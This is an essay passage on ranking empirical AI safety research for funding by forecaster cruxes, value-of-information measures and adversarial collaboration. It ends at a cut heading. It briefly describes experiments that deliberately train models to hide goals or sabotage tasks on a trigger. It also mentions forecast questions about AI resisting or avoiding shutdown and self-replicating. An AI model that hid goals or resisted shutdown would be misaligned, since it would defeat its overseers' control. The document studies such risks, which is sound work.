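# Using forecaster disagreements to decide which empirical AI safety research to fund

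## The funding question and the forecasters who disagree

Empirical AI safety research is the experimental study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, and of which safeguards work. Researchers run tests on AI models, or on people using them. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for the work. Informed people disagree, some by a factor of a hundred or more, about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. This makes it harder to decide what to fund, because an experiment that looks urgent to someone who puts the chance at one in five may look like a curiosity to someone who puts it at one in a thousand. One proposal is to ask the people who disagree which findings would change their minds, then fund the research that could produce those findings.

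### The experiments and who pays for them

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators give a model a task that requires a skill people could misuse, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how often it succeeds. Other researchers deliberately train a model to show a failure they fear, such as behaving well until a trigger appears and then sabotaging its task. They then apply the standard safety methods and check whether the bad behavior persists. In a novice trial, experimenters recruit volunteers without laboratory training, randomly assign half of them to work with an AI model, and compare how far each half gets with a biology procedure.

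The largest recent grant came from Coefficient Giving, the American foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In July 2026 it committed $160m to Resolution, a nonprofit then about a month old. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108m is firm and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs; the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient also supports Redwood Research with a $36m grant. Among smaller foundations, Longview directed over $60m in 2025, Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100m in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to donate $20m to $40m, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the funding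 platform Manifund.

Governments and companies often fund AI safety research together. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a £27m fund whose backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the usual award as £50,000 to £1m. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offered smaller grants of up to $50,000 in credits for its own training service. One of the experiments it suggested would test whether fine-tuning can improve a model's defensive cyber skills much more than its offensive ones.

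More funding may be coming. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since listed, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity (KQED, *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). But this money depends on the fortunes of the industry under study. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of even established donors' wealth depends on AI.

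These totals overstate how much money goes to experiments. Many of the Alignment Project's awards are for mathematics, learning theory or economics, and Resolution works on theory as well as experiments. A decisive experiment can also be hard to fund, because some studies need the newest models and a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI says independent researchers often lack.

Even so, funders have to turn most applicants away. The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applicants and funded 60. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the criteria for the first sift: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Reviewers can argue about feasibility from shared assumptions, but relevance is harder because it depends on which dangers a reviewer thinks are real.

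### What the experts disagree about

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity could never recover.) Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, puts it at effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, starts from that pair and asks what separates people like them. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here meant a system better at scientific research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for six of the statements:

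| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
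| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field sees two worldviews in the answers: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that an off switch would suffice and that the risks were overstated. The groups disagree sharply about the off switch but hardly at all about self-preservation, which might seem the natural thing to test. The first column calls for caution because every average in it is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests seven respondents, and because most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

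Field suspects that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well (the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on). Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and would also appear if being worried led people to read more. Field's own reading experiment offers little support for the theory. Each participant read one of four short texts, ranging from a vivid warning about the near future to an ordinary magazine piece, and opinions barely moved after any of them, though five minutes of reading is a weak treatment. The experiment leaves open the possibility, on which the funding proposal depends, that such people would respond to a result even if they don't respond to an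 argument.

### The proposal, step by step

The Forecasting Research Institute has done much of the work on this approach.

1. Find well-informed people who disagree about an ultimate question, U for short. Usually U is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Record each person's probability.
2. Collect narrower questions that might lie behind the disagreement, and word each one so that a study or an event will settle it by a fixed date.
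3. Ask each person how likely each answer is, and what they would then believe about U.
4. Rank the questions by the expected effect of their answers, and fund the studies that could answer those near the top.

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's belief about U. Some cruxes can't be resolved by laboratory research. For example, someone's estimate might depend heavily on whether governments will cooperate in a crisis.

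### Forecasts and how they should move

A probability forecast gives the probability of an event. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another does, or does not, happen. Under Bayesian updating, the rule that connects the two, a person who learns something new should shift toward whichever hypothesis made it more likely.

Suppose researchers plan to train a model to hide a goal, and then to check whether standard safety training removes it. Call it Q if the goal survives. Ana puts U at 10%. She thinks Q has an 80% chance of happening if the world is heading for catastrophe, and a 30% chance if it is not. Her numbers then imply the following:

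- Probability of Q: (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.30) = 0.35
- Probability of U if Q happens: 0.08 ÷ 0.35, or about 23%
- Probability of U if Q does not happen: 0.02 ÷ 0.65, or about 3%

The average of the last two figures, weighted by the chance of each result, is 10%, which was Ana's starting estimate. This must be so, because if she expected the study to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it today. Interviewers usually skip the 80% and the 30% and ask directly for the two conditional forecasts. They can then use this averaging rule to check whether a person's answers are consistent.

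Nobody can yet check whether the answers are right. Forecasters normally earn trust by being scored on many questions. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, but on questions that resolved within months or a few years. A question about 2100 has no outcome to score against yet. Adding more forecasters does not help, because all their forecasts about an event would be scored against the same outcome.

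Waiting until 2100 would not settle much. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that in a 2022 tournament, AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If humanity survives, the experts' penalty is 0.0009 and the superforecasters' is about 0.00001, a difference that their scores on one ordinary question would outweigh. If humanity does not survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts. In Ana's case, a judge can score her 35% for Q within a year or two and see whether she moves to 23% when Q comes in, but still won't know whether 23% was correct.

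### Double crux

This field took the word "crux" from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. CFAR published an explanation of its technique, double crux, in 2016. In double crux, two people who disagree about a claim A, such as that middle-school students should wear uniforms, look for a second claim B. They must also disagree about B, and each must be willing to change their mind about A if they change their mind about B. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes.

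The procedure has five steps. The partners first find a disagreement, which can be as mild as 60% against 90% confidence. They pin down its terms with specific test cases. They then look for cruxes, first separately and then together, by saying what would make them stop believing the claim. In the fourth step, called "resonate", they imagine a crux settled each way and notice whether their view of the original claim would really shift. Finally, they repeat the process, often moving from that crux to an even more concrete one, until they reach something they could look up or test.

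CFAR counts finding B as a success even before anyone has settled whether B is true, because the two people now agree on what their dispute depends on. The evidence for the method was thin. CFAR drew on its workshop experience, admitted that it had not worked out how people find cruxes, and asked readers for anecdotes. The later handbook chapter, Sabien's *Double Crux*, is still labelled "Preliminary/tentative". The all-or-nothing definition is stricter than a funder needs. CFAR allows for people who have eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their minds, and most beliefs about AI risk are probably more like that. Forecasting studies therefore measure how much an answer would change someone's forecast and do not require a full reversal.

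### Adversarial collaboration

Adversarial collaboration comes from experimental psychology. Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for work on human judgment, wanted a replacement for the exchange of hostile critiques and replies in journals. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out eight rules, here in shortened form:

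1. Before writing a critique, consider proposing joint research, with a trusted colleague as arbiter if the differences are deep.
2. Agree on a first study. Each side names results that would change its mind at least to some extent, and says how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. If the sides dispute unpublished data, include a replication.
4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
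5. Agree to publish together, with separate discussions of limited length if disagreement remains.
6. Leave the data with the arbiter, who may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. Work quickly, to deadlines fixed beforehand.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish.

Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about a famous error. Many people who are told about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if the question asked for numbers ("of 100 people like Linda, how many...") and used a phrase less ambiguous than "and". In the first experiment, the error persisted with the new phrases. It disappeared in Hertwig's follow-up, which had no filler items, but returned in Kahneman's, which had extra ones. Each man had an experiment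 that supported his view, and they published rival interpretations. Mellers and colleagues judged a collaboration by whether it yields surprising results and new testable hypotheses, so they did not regard this one as a failure.

Kahneman came to expect such endings. In a lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, he described an earlier series of experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. She would agree beforehand that a certain result would contradict her theory, then find a reason why it didn't within minutes of seeing it. He did the same when his own theory was tested. Kahneman called this a gain of 15 IQ points, and he thought the new explanations were sincere. The extra assumption that would rescue a theory is easier to think of once the result is known, because a person can work backward from it. These are one man's recollections, but they matter for step 3 of the proposal,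 which relies on people to predict how they will react to results they do not expect. If Kahneman was right, they will tend to change their minds less than they predict.

AI risk adds its own difficulties. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that both sides rely so heavily on thought experiments that they would have little to test. A commenter doubts that many capable skeptics would care enough to take part.

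### Moving a belief, narrowing a gap, improving a decision

People who recommend crux-finding to funders may want any of three things, and a study can deliver one without the others. Suppose a second forecaster, Ben, puts U at 0.5% but agrees with Ana about the 80% and the 30%. If Q happens, Ana goes from 10% to 23% and Ben from 0.5% to about 1.3%. The study has moved both of them, but it has also widened the gap between them from 9.5 percentage points to more than 21. Measured in odds, the gap stays the same whichever way the study comes out, with Ana's odds about 22 times Ben's both before and after. To narrow the gap in odds, researchers would need a result that Ana and Ben weigh differently.

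Suppose a foundation will fund work on emergency shutdown systems if it thinks the probability of U is above 1%, and will otherwise spend the money elsewhere. If the foundation shares Ana's view, the study can't change its choice, because her estimate will be above 1% whatever the result. If it shares Ben's view, the result determines whether it funds the work, even though his estimate moves by less than one percentage point.

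## How to measure what an answer would do to beliefs

Ana, the forecaster who puts existential catastrophe at 10%, would move to 23% if a model's hidden goal survived safety training and to 3% if it did not. A funder comparing that study with twenty others needs one number for how far each is likely to move her and another for how much each is likely to change the gap between her and Ben, who is at 0.5%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines both measures. It is the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2023 collaboration between people worried about AI and skeptics, and it uses the measures to rank the questions that participants proposed.

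### Belief value of information

Both measures are based on the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In base 10, a forecast of 100% for the actual outcome scores 0, 10% scores −1 and 1% scores −2. A forecaster who was nearly certain of the wrong answer therefore gets a very low score.

Suppose a forecaster ought to say q but goes on saying p. Statisticians call the average loss in log score the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p:

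D(q ‖ p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they separate. To get the belief value of information (belief VOI) of a question C, take the divergence between the new forecast and the old one for each answer, and weight it by the chance of that answer:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C) ‖ P(U))

In words, it is the improvement in log score on U that a forecaster expects from learning the answer to C. The institute's example is a forecaster called Alice, who puts U at 20%. C is that AI will show by 2030 that it can replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Alice gives C a 35% chance and would put U at 28% if it happened. Her forecasts must average out to 20%, so she would be at 15.7% if it did not. Rounding only at the end of each step gives:

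- Divergence if C happens: 0.28 × log(0.28 ÷ 0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72 ÷ 0.80) = 0.00797
- Divergence if it does not: 0.157 × log(0.157 ÷ 0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843 ÷ 0.80) = 0.00267
- VOI: (0.35 × 0.00797) + (0.65 × 0.00267) = 0.0045

P(C) multiplied by P(U given C) is the probability that both happen, so we can rewrite the formula as a sum over the four possible combinations of C and U. Each term is the probability of the combination multiplied by the log of the ratio of that probability to what it would be if C and U were independent. Information theorists call this sum the mutual information of C and U.

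| Combination | Alice's probability | Probability if unrelated | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and U | 0.098 | 0.070 | +0.01432 |
| C without U | 0.252 | 0.280 | −0.01153 |
| U without C | 0.102 | 0.130 | −0.01074 |
| Neither | 0.548 | 0.520 | +0.01248 |

The contributions add up to 0.0045 again. If Alice thought that C had no bearing on U, the two probability columns would match and the VOI would be zero. Mutual information can't be negative, so no forecaster can consistently expect an answer to make her forecasts worse. Mutual information is also symmetric, so Alice should expect to learn exactly as much about C from U as about U from C.

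A single answer can leave Alice less sure. If C happens, she goes from 20% to 28%, which is closer to an even chance, and her uncertainty (the entropy of U, in the same units) rises from 0.217 to 0.258. A funder shouldn't count a study as a failure because it left people less certain than before. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the institute, equates the divergence after a yes with the fall in uncertainty after a yes, but the two are equal only when averaged over both answers.

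### Percent of maximum

A VOI of 0.0045 is easier to interpret as a share of the maximum possible. The most informative question Alice could ask is U itself, and the expected gain from learning U is its entropy, 0.2173. The VOI of her question about self-replication is 2.08% of that, which the institute calls the question's percent of maximum (POM). The choice of base 10 doesn't affect this percentage, because a different base would rescale the VOI and the maximum by the same factor.

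The maximum VOI depends heavily on a person's starting forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues put it at about 0.24 for someone who gives U a 25% chance and 0.0034 for someone who gives it 0.1%, a ratio of about 70. A person who is almost sure that U won't happen expects to learn almost nothing even from an oracle, since it will nearly always confirm her view. The hidden-goal study has a VOI of 0.021 for Ana and 0.0012 for Ben, so it is about 18 times as informative for her. The gap is much smaller as a share of each person's maximum, at 15% for Ana and 8% for Ben.

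A crux can score a small percentage of the maximum and still change a forecaster's estimate a lot. The institute describes a forecaster at 1% who gives a crux a 20% chance, and who would go to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. That crux would more than triple the estimate or more than halve it, but it scores only about 10% of the maximum. A question that scores 2% is therefore a respectable crux, and it is unrealistic to expect one experiment to supply half of what there is to know about U.

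### Logs or percentage points

A simpler measure would be the average movement in percentage points. By this measure, Alice's question would move her 5.6 points, and Ana's study would move Ana 9 points and Ben half a point. Rosenberg and colleagues preferred logs because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a change from 15% to 18%, and many of their forecasters were working with very low probabilities.

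In percentage points, the move from 15% to 18% is 30 times as large as the other change. Measured by divergence, it is still about nine times as large (0.0015 against 0.00017). The smaller change ranks higher only when each divergence is divided by the forecaster's maximum, which gives about 5% for the smaller change and 0.8% for the larger. So POM, more than the logarithm, keeps the skeptics' cruxes from looking negligible beside those of the worried group.

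POM gives equal weight to reducing a skeptic's uncertainty and a worried person's, which a funder may not want. If the harm that a grant might avert is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, a change of ten percentage points in a forecast near 20% matters more than a change of a tenth of a point in one near 0.1%. Neither scale measures whether the answer would change what the funder pays for, which is the subject of decision value of information.

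### What goes into the formula

In the 2023 study, the forecasters gave three probabilities for each question. In an example from *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public release of the data and code, a skeptic called Eve put U at 3%, gave a question about AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15% chance of a yes, and would have kept U at 3% after a yes. The VOI is therefore zero. Eve didn't have to give a probability for U after a no, because the researchers calculated it using the averaging rule.

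This saves the forecaster some effort, but it gives up most of the rule's use as a consistency check, because researchers can detect only impossible combinations from three numbers. For example, someone who gives U a 0.1% chance, gives C a 20% chance, and would raise U to 1% if C happened has made an error. The cases where C happens would alone contribute 0.2 percentage points to the probability of U, which is more than the 0.1% total.

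The conditional forecasts can also reflect what an event would reveal, as well as what it would cause. A forecaster might be more worried if the United States passed strict AI laws without thinking that the laws do harm, because passing them could be a sign that something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their wording allowed either reading, and judge from the written explanations that most participants considered everything the event would imply about the world. Belief VOI therefore measures how good an event is as evidence, not whether causing it would make people safer.

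Small differences in a forecaster's answers can greatly change the VOI. Suppose her current forecast is 0.1%, she gives C a 5% chance, and she is unsure whether a yes would move her to 0.2% or to 1%. The question's VOI is about 0.3% of her maximum if she would move to 0.2%, and more than 10% if she would move to 1%. A fivefold range in one conditional forecast therefore produces a fortyfold range in the VOI.

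Repeated measurements suggest this is a problem in practice. McCaslin and colleagues collected one-minute forecasts from superforecasters and then, about two months later, twenty-minute forecasts on mostly the same questions. For questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between the early and late VOI figures was only 0.03. One question that every respondent had rated at zero in the quick round came second in the slower one. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the correlation was 0.99, though one person's extreme answers accounted for the top score in both rounds. Some of the changes may reflect real changes of mind or the rewording of questions. Even so, a single round of forecasts is weak evidence for ranking the questions that resolve by 2030, which are the ones a funder could act on.

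One objection to putting a single probability into the formula is more basic. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance, not randomness. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, and a decision-maker who cares about stars should know both figures. A forecaster with this kind of uncertainty about U has a range of VOIs for each question. The simplest remedy is to calculate the VOIs at both ends of the forecaster's range for U and check whether the ranking of the questions changes.

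### Cruxes and red flags

Belief VOI averages over possible outcomes, so it gives little weight to improbable events. This is a defect for some purposes, such as finding red flags. A red flag is an event that would greatly raise someone's estimate if it happened, however unlikely it is. To find red flags, one can rank events by how much P(U given C) exceeds P(U), ignoring P(C).

One of the red flags in the 2023 study was a pair of disasters within three years in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people, or did damage on a similar scale. The median skeptic started at 0.1%, would have gone to 1.3% if this happened by 2030, and gave it about a 0.2% chance. For a person with exactly those numbers, the VOI is about 0.00002. A question with an even chance of a yes, which would move the same person to 0.13% or 0.07%, also has a VOI of about 0.00002. Belief VOI therefore ranks the two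 questions as equals, even though the disasters would multiply her estimate by thirteen and either answer to the second question would change it by only 0.03 percentage points.

The two lists suit different kinds of work. A funder choosing an experiment to run next year wants questions with a high VOI, because an experiment that almost certainly returns the expected answer probably won't change anyone's beliefs. Someone designing a monitoring system wants the red flags, because even people who think a disaster is unlikely can want to agree beforehand on what would count as one.

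### Value of discrimination

Belief VOI concerns one person. To measure disagreement between two people, the institute adds the divergences in both directions. If Alice's probability is a and Bob's is b, their disagreement is D(a ‖ b) + D(b ‖ a). The first term is what Bob would gain in log score by adopting Alice's probability if she were right, and the second is the same with their roles reversed. Adding the two avoids having to decide who is right. The sum equals the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds.

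The value of discrimination (VOD) is their disagreement now, minus the disagreement they should expect once C resolves:

VOD = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if C + (1 − w) × disagreement if not C]

C is a convergent crux if its VOD is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative. The weight w is the probability of C, which Alice and Bob may also disagree about. The institute pools their two figures by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead could give results that don't add up to 100%. If Alice gave C 99% and Bob gave it 1%, C and not-C would each get about 10%. Pooling their odds, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, gives even odds.

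Rosenberg and colleagues use those figures in their example. C is the arrival of AGI.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI | 99% | 1% |
| Probability of U now | 60% | 1% |
| Probability of U if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| Probability of U if it does not | 60% | 0.404% |

- Disagreement now: 0.59 × 2.17 = 1.28
- Disagreement if AGI arrives: 0
- Disagreement if it does not: 0.596 × 2.57 = 1.53, or about 1.5
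- VOD: 1.28 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.53), or about 0.52

The institute divides the expected convergence by the initial disagreement to get a percent of maximum, which is about 40% for this question. Alice's belief VOI is zero, since she will be at 60% either way. All of the expected convergence comes from the possibility that Bob is wrong about AGI.

The figure of 0.52 uses the pooled weight, so it is what someone halfway between Alice and Bob would expect, and neither of them expects it. Alice is nearly sure that AGI will arrive, so she expects the disagreement to nearly disappear. Bob is nearly sure that it won't. If he uses his own 1%, he expects the disagreement to grow from 1.28 to about 1.52, which makes the question a divergent crux by his estimate. Before calling a question convergent, a funder should calculate VOD with the pooled weight and with each side's own weight.

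In another of the institute's examples, the two sides come much closer to sharing a single crux. One person puts the probability of extinction at 1% and the other at 40%, but both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would fall below 1% if it didn't. Nearly all of their disagreement about extinction comes from their disagreement about growth. Either answer would bring their forecasts together, and the VOD is 99.3% of the maximum.

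The hidden-goal study has a much smaller VOD for Ana and Ben, about 5% of their disagreement. Suppose instead that Ben thinks we can learn nothing about real models from experiments on deliberately corrupted ones. He would then stay at 0.5% whatever the result, while still giving the goal about a 30% chance of surviving. The VOD would fall to about −11%, only because Ben interprets the possible results differently.

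A related calculation shows how much each side expects the other to learn. It combines Bob's divergences with Alice's probability of C to get Alice's expectation for Bob. In the AGI example, Alice expects Bob to learn about 90 times as much as he expects to learn himself. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a large difference of this kind is an opportunity for a bet. It also identifies a question whose answer would count against one side's forecasts well before anybody knows the answer to U.

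### What one forecaster can expect

The averaging rule, also known as conservation of expected evidence, limits how big a chance of a large update a funder can ask a skeptic to expect. Suppose a skeptic's estimate is 0.1%, and let r be the chance she gives to its one day being 1% or higher. Those cases contribute at least r × 1% to her average future estimate, which has to equal 0.1%, so r can't be more than 10%. It can be 10% only if her estimate falls to zero in all the other cases. If she would never go below 0.05%, the limit is about 5%. McCaslin and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a forecaster at one in a million can expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching 0.1%.

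The rule holds whenever the forecaster's beliefs are consistent and she expects to update by Bayes' rule. The limit covers everything she might learn, taken together, so ten experiments don't raise it to 100%. To be consistent, a skeptic almost has to say that no likely finding would change her estimate much, even if that sounds stubborn.

The limit applies to a forecaster's own expectations, which may be wrong. Ana thinks catastrophe is twenty times as likely as Ben does, so she also thinks it more likely that Ben will see evidence that alarms him. Experiments on skeptics' cruxes can still be useful. Skeptics expect most of these experiments to be mildly reassuring, and a funder should get the worried side to agree beforehand to treat that result as evidence too.

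### What two forecasters can expect of each other

If Ana and Ben are both reasonable, they might seem able to settle their dispute by talking. Aumann (1976) proved a theorem to this effect in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Suppose two people start with the same prior (the probabilities they held before receiving any private information) and then learn different things. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

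To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ana gives an event a 60% probability and Ben gives it 30%. Take the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between them. In every one of those situations, Ana's information puts her at 60%, so the event's average probability over the whole set is 60%. The same argument for Ben gives 30%. This is a contradiction, because they share a prior and are averaging over the same set, so the two averages must be equal.

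Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people who think every bias is equally likely each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, while the other gets tails and puts it at one-third. When they exchange these numbers, each can deduce what the other saw, and both revise to one-half. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they may need more rounds of announcing and revising their probabilities before they agree.

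Forecasters of AI risk have shared their forecasts with one another many times and remain far apart, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must fail. Aumann suggests that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias. He also says that people with different priors can't be expected to agree just by exchanging opinions. This second possibility makes a case for experiments, because people with different priors need evidence that neither side has seen yet. If they merely had different information, they could pool it by talking.

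*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) models two Bayesians who have different priors, know each other's priors, and will both see the result of an experiment. They agree on how likely each result is in each possible state of the world. The paper proves that each person expects the evidence, on average, to move the other person's estimate toward his or her own prior, but not past it. The more informative the experiment, the larger the move each expects. With more than two ordered states, the theorem requires conditions on how the priors and results line up, but these always hold for a yes-or-no question such as U.

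Ana and Ben's hidden-goal study fits the model. Each forecaster expects their own estimate to stay the same on average and the other's to move closer to it. Ana gives the alarming result a 35% chance and expects Ben's estimate to rise from 0.5% to an average of 0.56%. Ben gives that result a 30% chance and expects Ana's to fall from 10% to an average of 9.1%.

Both therefore expect the gap in percentage points to shrink, and Kartik and colleagues prove that this holds in general under their assumptions. The gap shrinks on average, but a particular result can still widen it, as the alarming result would here. If the experiment revealed the whole truth, both would expect to agree completely afterward, but each would still expect the other's belief to change more.

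A funder should therefore be careful about treating it as strong support for a study when each camp says the study would help persuade the other. People with different priors will expect this of any informative experiment whose meaning they agree on. A funder can get better evidence by asking each camp how likely it thinks each result is and how far that result would move its own estimate.

The theorem also helps to interpret a negative VOD. If two people agree on how likely each result is when U is true and when it is false, the gap between their log odds stays fixed, as it does for Ana and Ben. The gap between their probabilities can still change, but both expect it to shrink, so VOD can't be negative with any weight between Ana's and Ben's. A divergent crux is therefore a sign that the two sides disagree about what the answer would mean, as Ana and Ben did once he dismissed experiments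 on corrupted models.

### When people disagree about what evidence means

Under the usual assumptions, two Bayesians who each give the truth some probability, however small, will both find it after enough informative observations. If they see the same evidence, they must therefore end up agreeing, even if they started with different priors. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed how much this result depends on people knowing what the evidence means.

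In a safety-testing version of their simplest example, Ana and Ben watch an endless series of tests on AI models. Ana is almost certain that the failure rate will be very close to 70% if the danger is real and 30% if it isn't. Ben expects 75% and 25%. Both also allow a tiny chance that the tests are uninformative and could produce any failure rate. After thousands of tests, the rate settles at 70%. Ana concludes that the danger is real. That rate fits neither of Ben's predictions, so he decides that the tests were uninformative and returns to his prior.

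Before the series of tests began, each person was almost sure that they would learn the truth and that the other would not. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if two such people start with probabilities of one-third and two-thirds, they will finish at least one-third apart. This holds however small their doubt about the tests and however small the difference between the two predicted rates, as long as each person's range of expected rates is narrower than that difference.

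This can be reasonable. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors searching a country for a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and at three sites it looks conclusive. But if the inspectors find it in every building in the country, they should suspect their instruments. Similarly, if every model fails a safety test, the danger might be universal or the test might be badly designed, and people with different priors will disagree about which is more likely.

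The theorem concerns what happens after infinitely many observations, and it shows only that for every standard model of learning, some tiny doubt would prevent agreement, not that every doubt would. Under an extra continuity condition, lasting disagreement can arise when the probability people assign to surprising failure rates falls off slowly with distance from what they expected, but not when it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs will be close together for a long stretch in the middle, before they begin to diverge.

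That middle stretch is the part of the theory most relevant to grants, since a funder will pay for a handful of experiments, not an infinite series. But it depends on the doubt being small, and doubts about AI experiments often aren't. Rosenberg and colleagues describe how this could affect even a plain question, such as whether an AI will resist being shut down. A worried forecaster, asked to suppose the answer is yes, may picture a system defying a government, while a skeptic may picture a harmless incident that meets the wording. Both may then report honest conditional forecasts about two different events.

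Interviewers can detect this without asking any new questions. The probability of C if U is true equals P(C) × P(U given C) ÷ P(U). For the Alice who started at 20%, this is 49%, and the corresponding probability if U is false is 31.5%, so a yes multiplies her odds on U by about 1.6. In the AGI example, Bob's probabilities are 60% and 0.4%, a factor of nearly 150, while the other Alice's are both 99%, a factor of exactly 1. When two people's factors are that far apart, they should discuss what the result would show before anyone funds the experiment, and perhaps change it until the factors are closer.

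## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's first large project on existential risk tested whether well-informed people who disagree would converge if they had months to argue and money at stake. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the chances that AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes would kill much or all of humanity. They mostly failed to persuade one another, and that failure led to the institute's later studies, which looked for cruxes.

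### Who took part and what they did

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, planned the tournament with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier contests had identified the superforecasters. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger explained that people kept citing one man's opinion, the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Karger and Tetlock wanted estimates from many people answering the same carefully defined questions.

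The organizers recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. About 500 people had applied, and analysts decided who counted as an expert from their publications and work history. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. There was selection among superforecasters too, as three told Karger they were staying out because they thought the experts were wrong.

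The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and they revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the two kinds of team, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and reasons, and made final changes.

Every participant answered the main risk questions for 2030, 2050 and 2100, as well as a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction by AI included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Participants also had to write down their reasons, and together they wrote more than five million words.

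### Paying for forecasts about 2100

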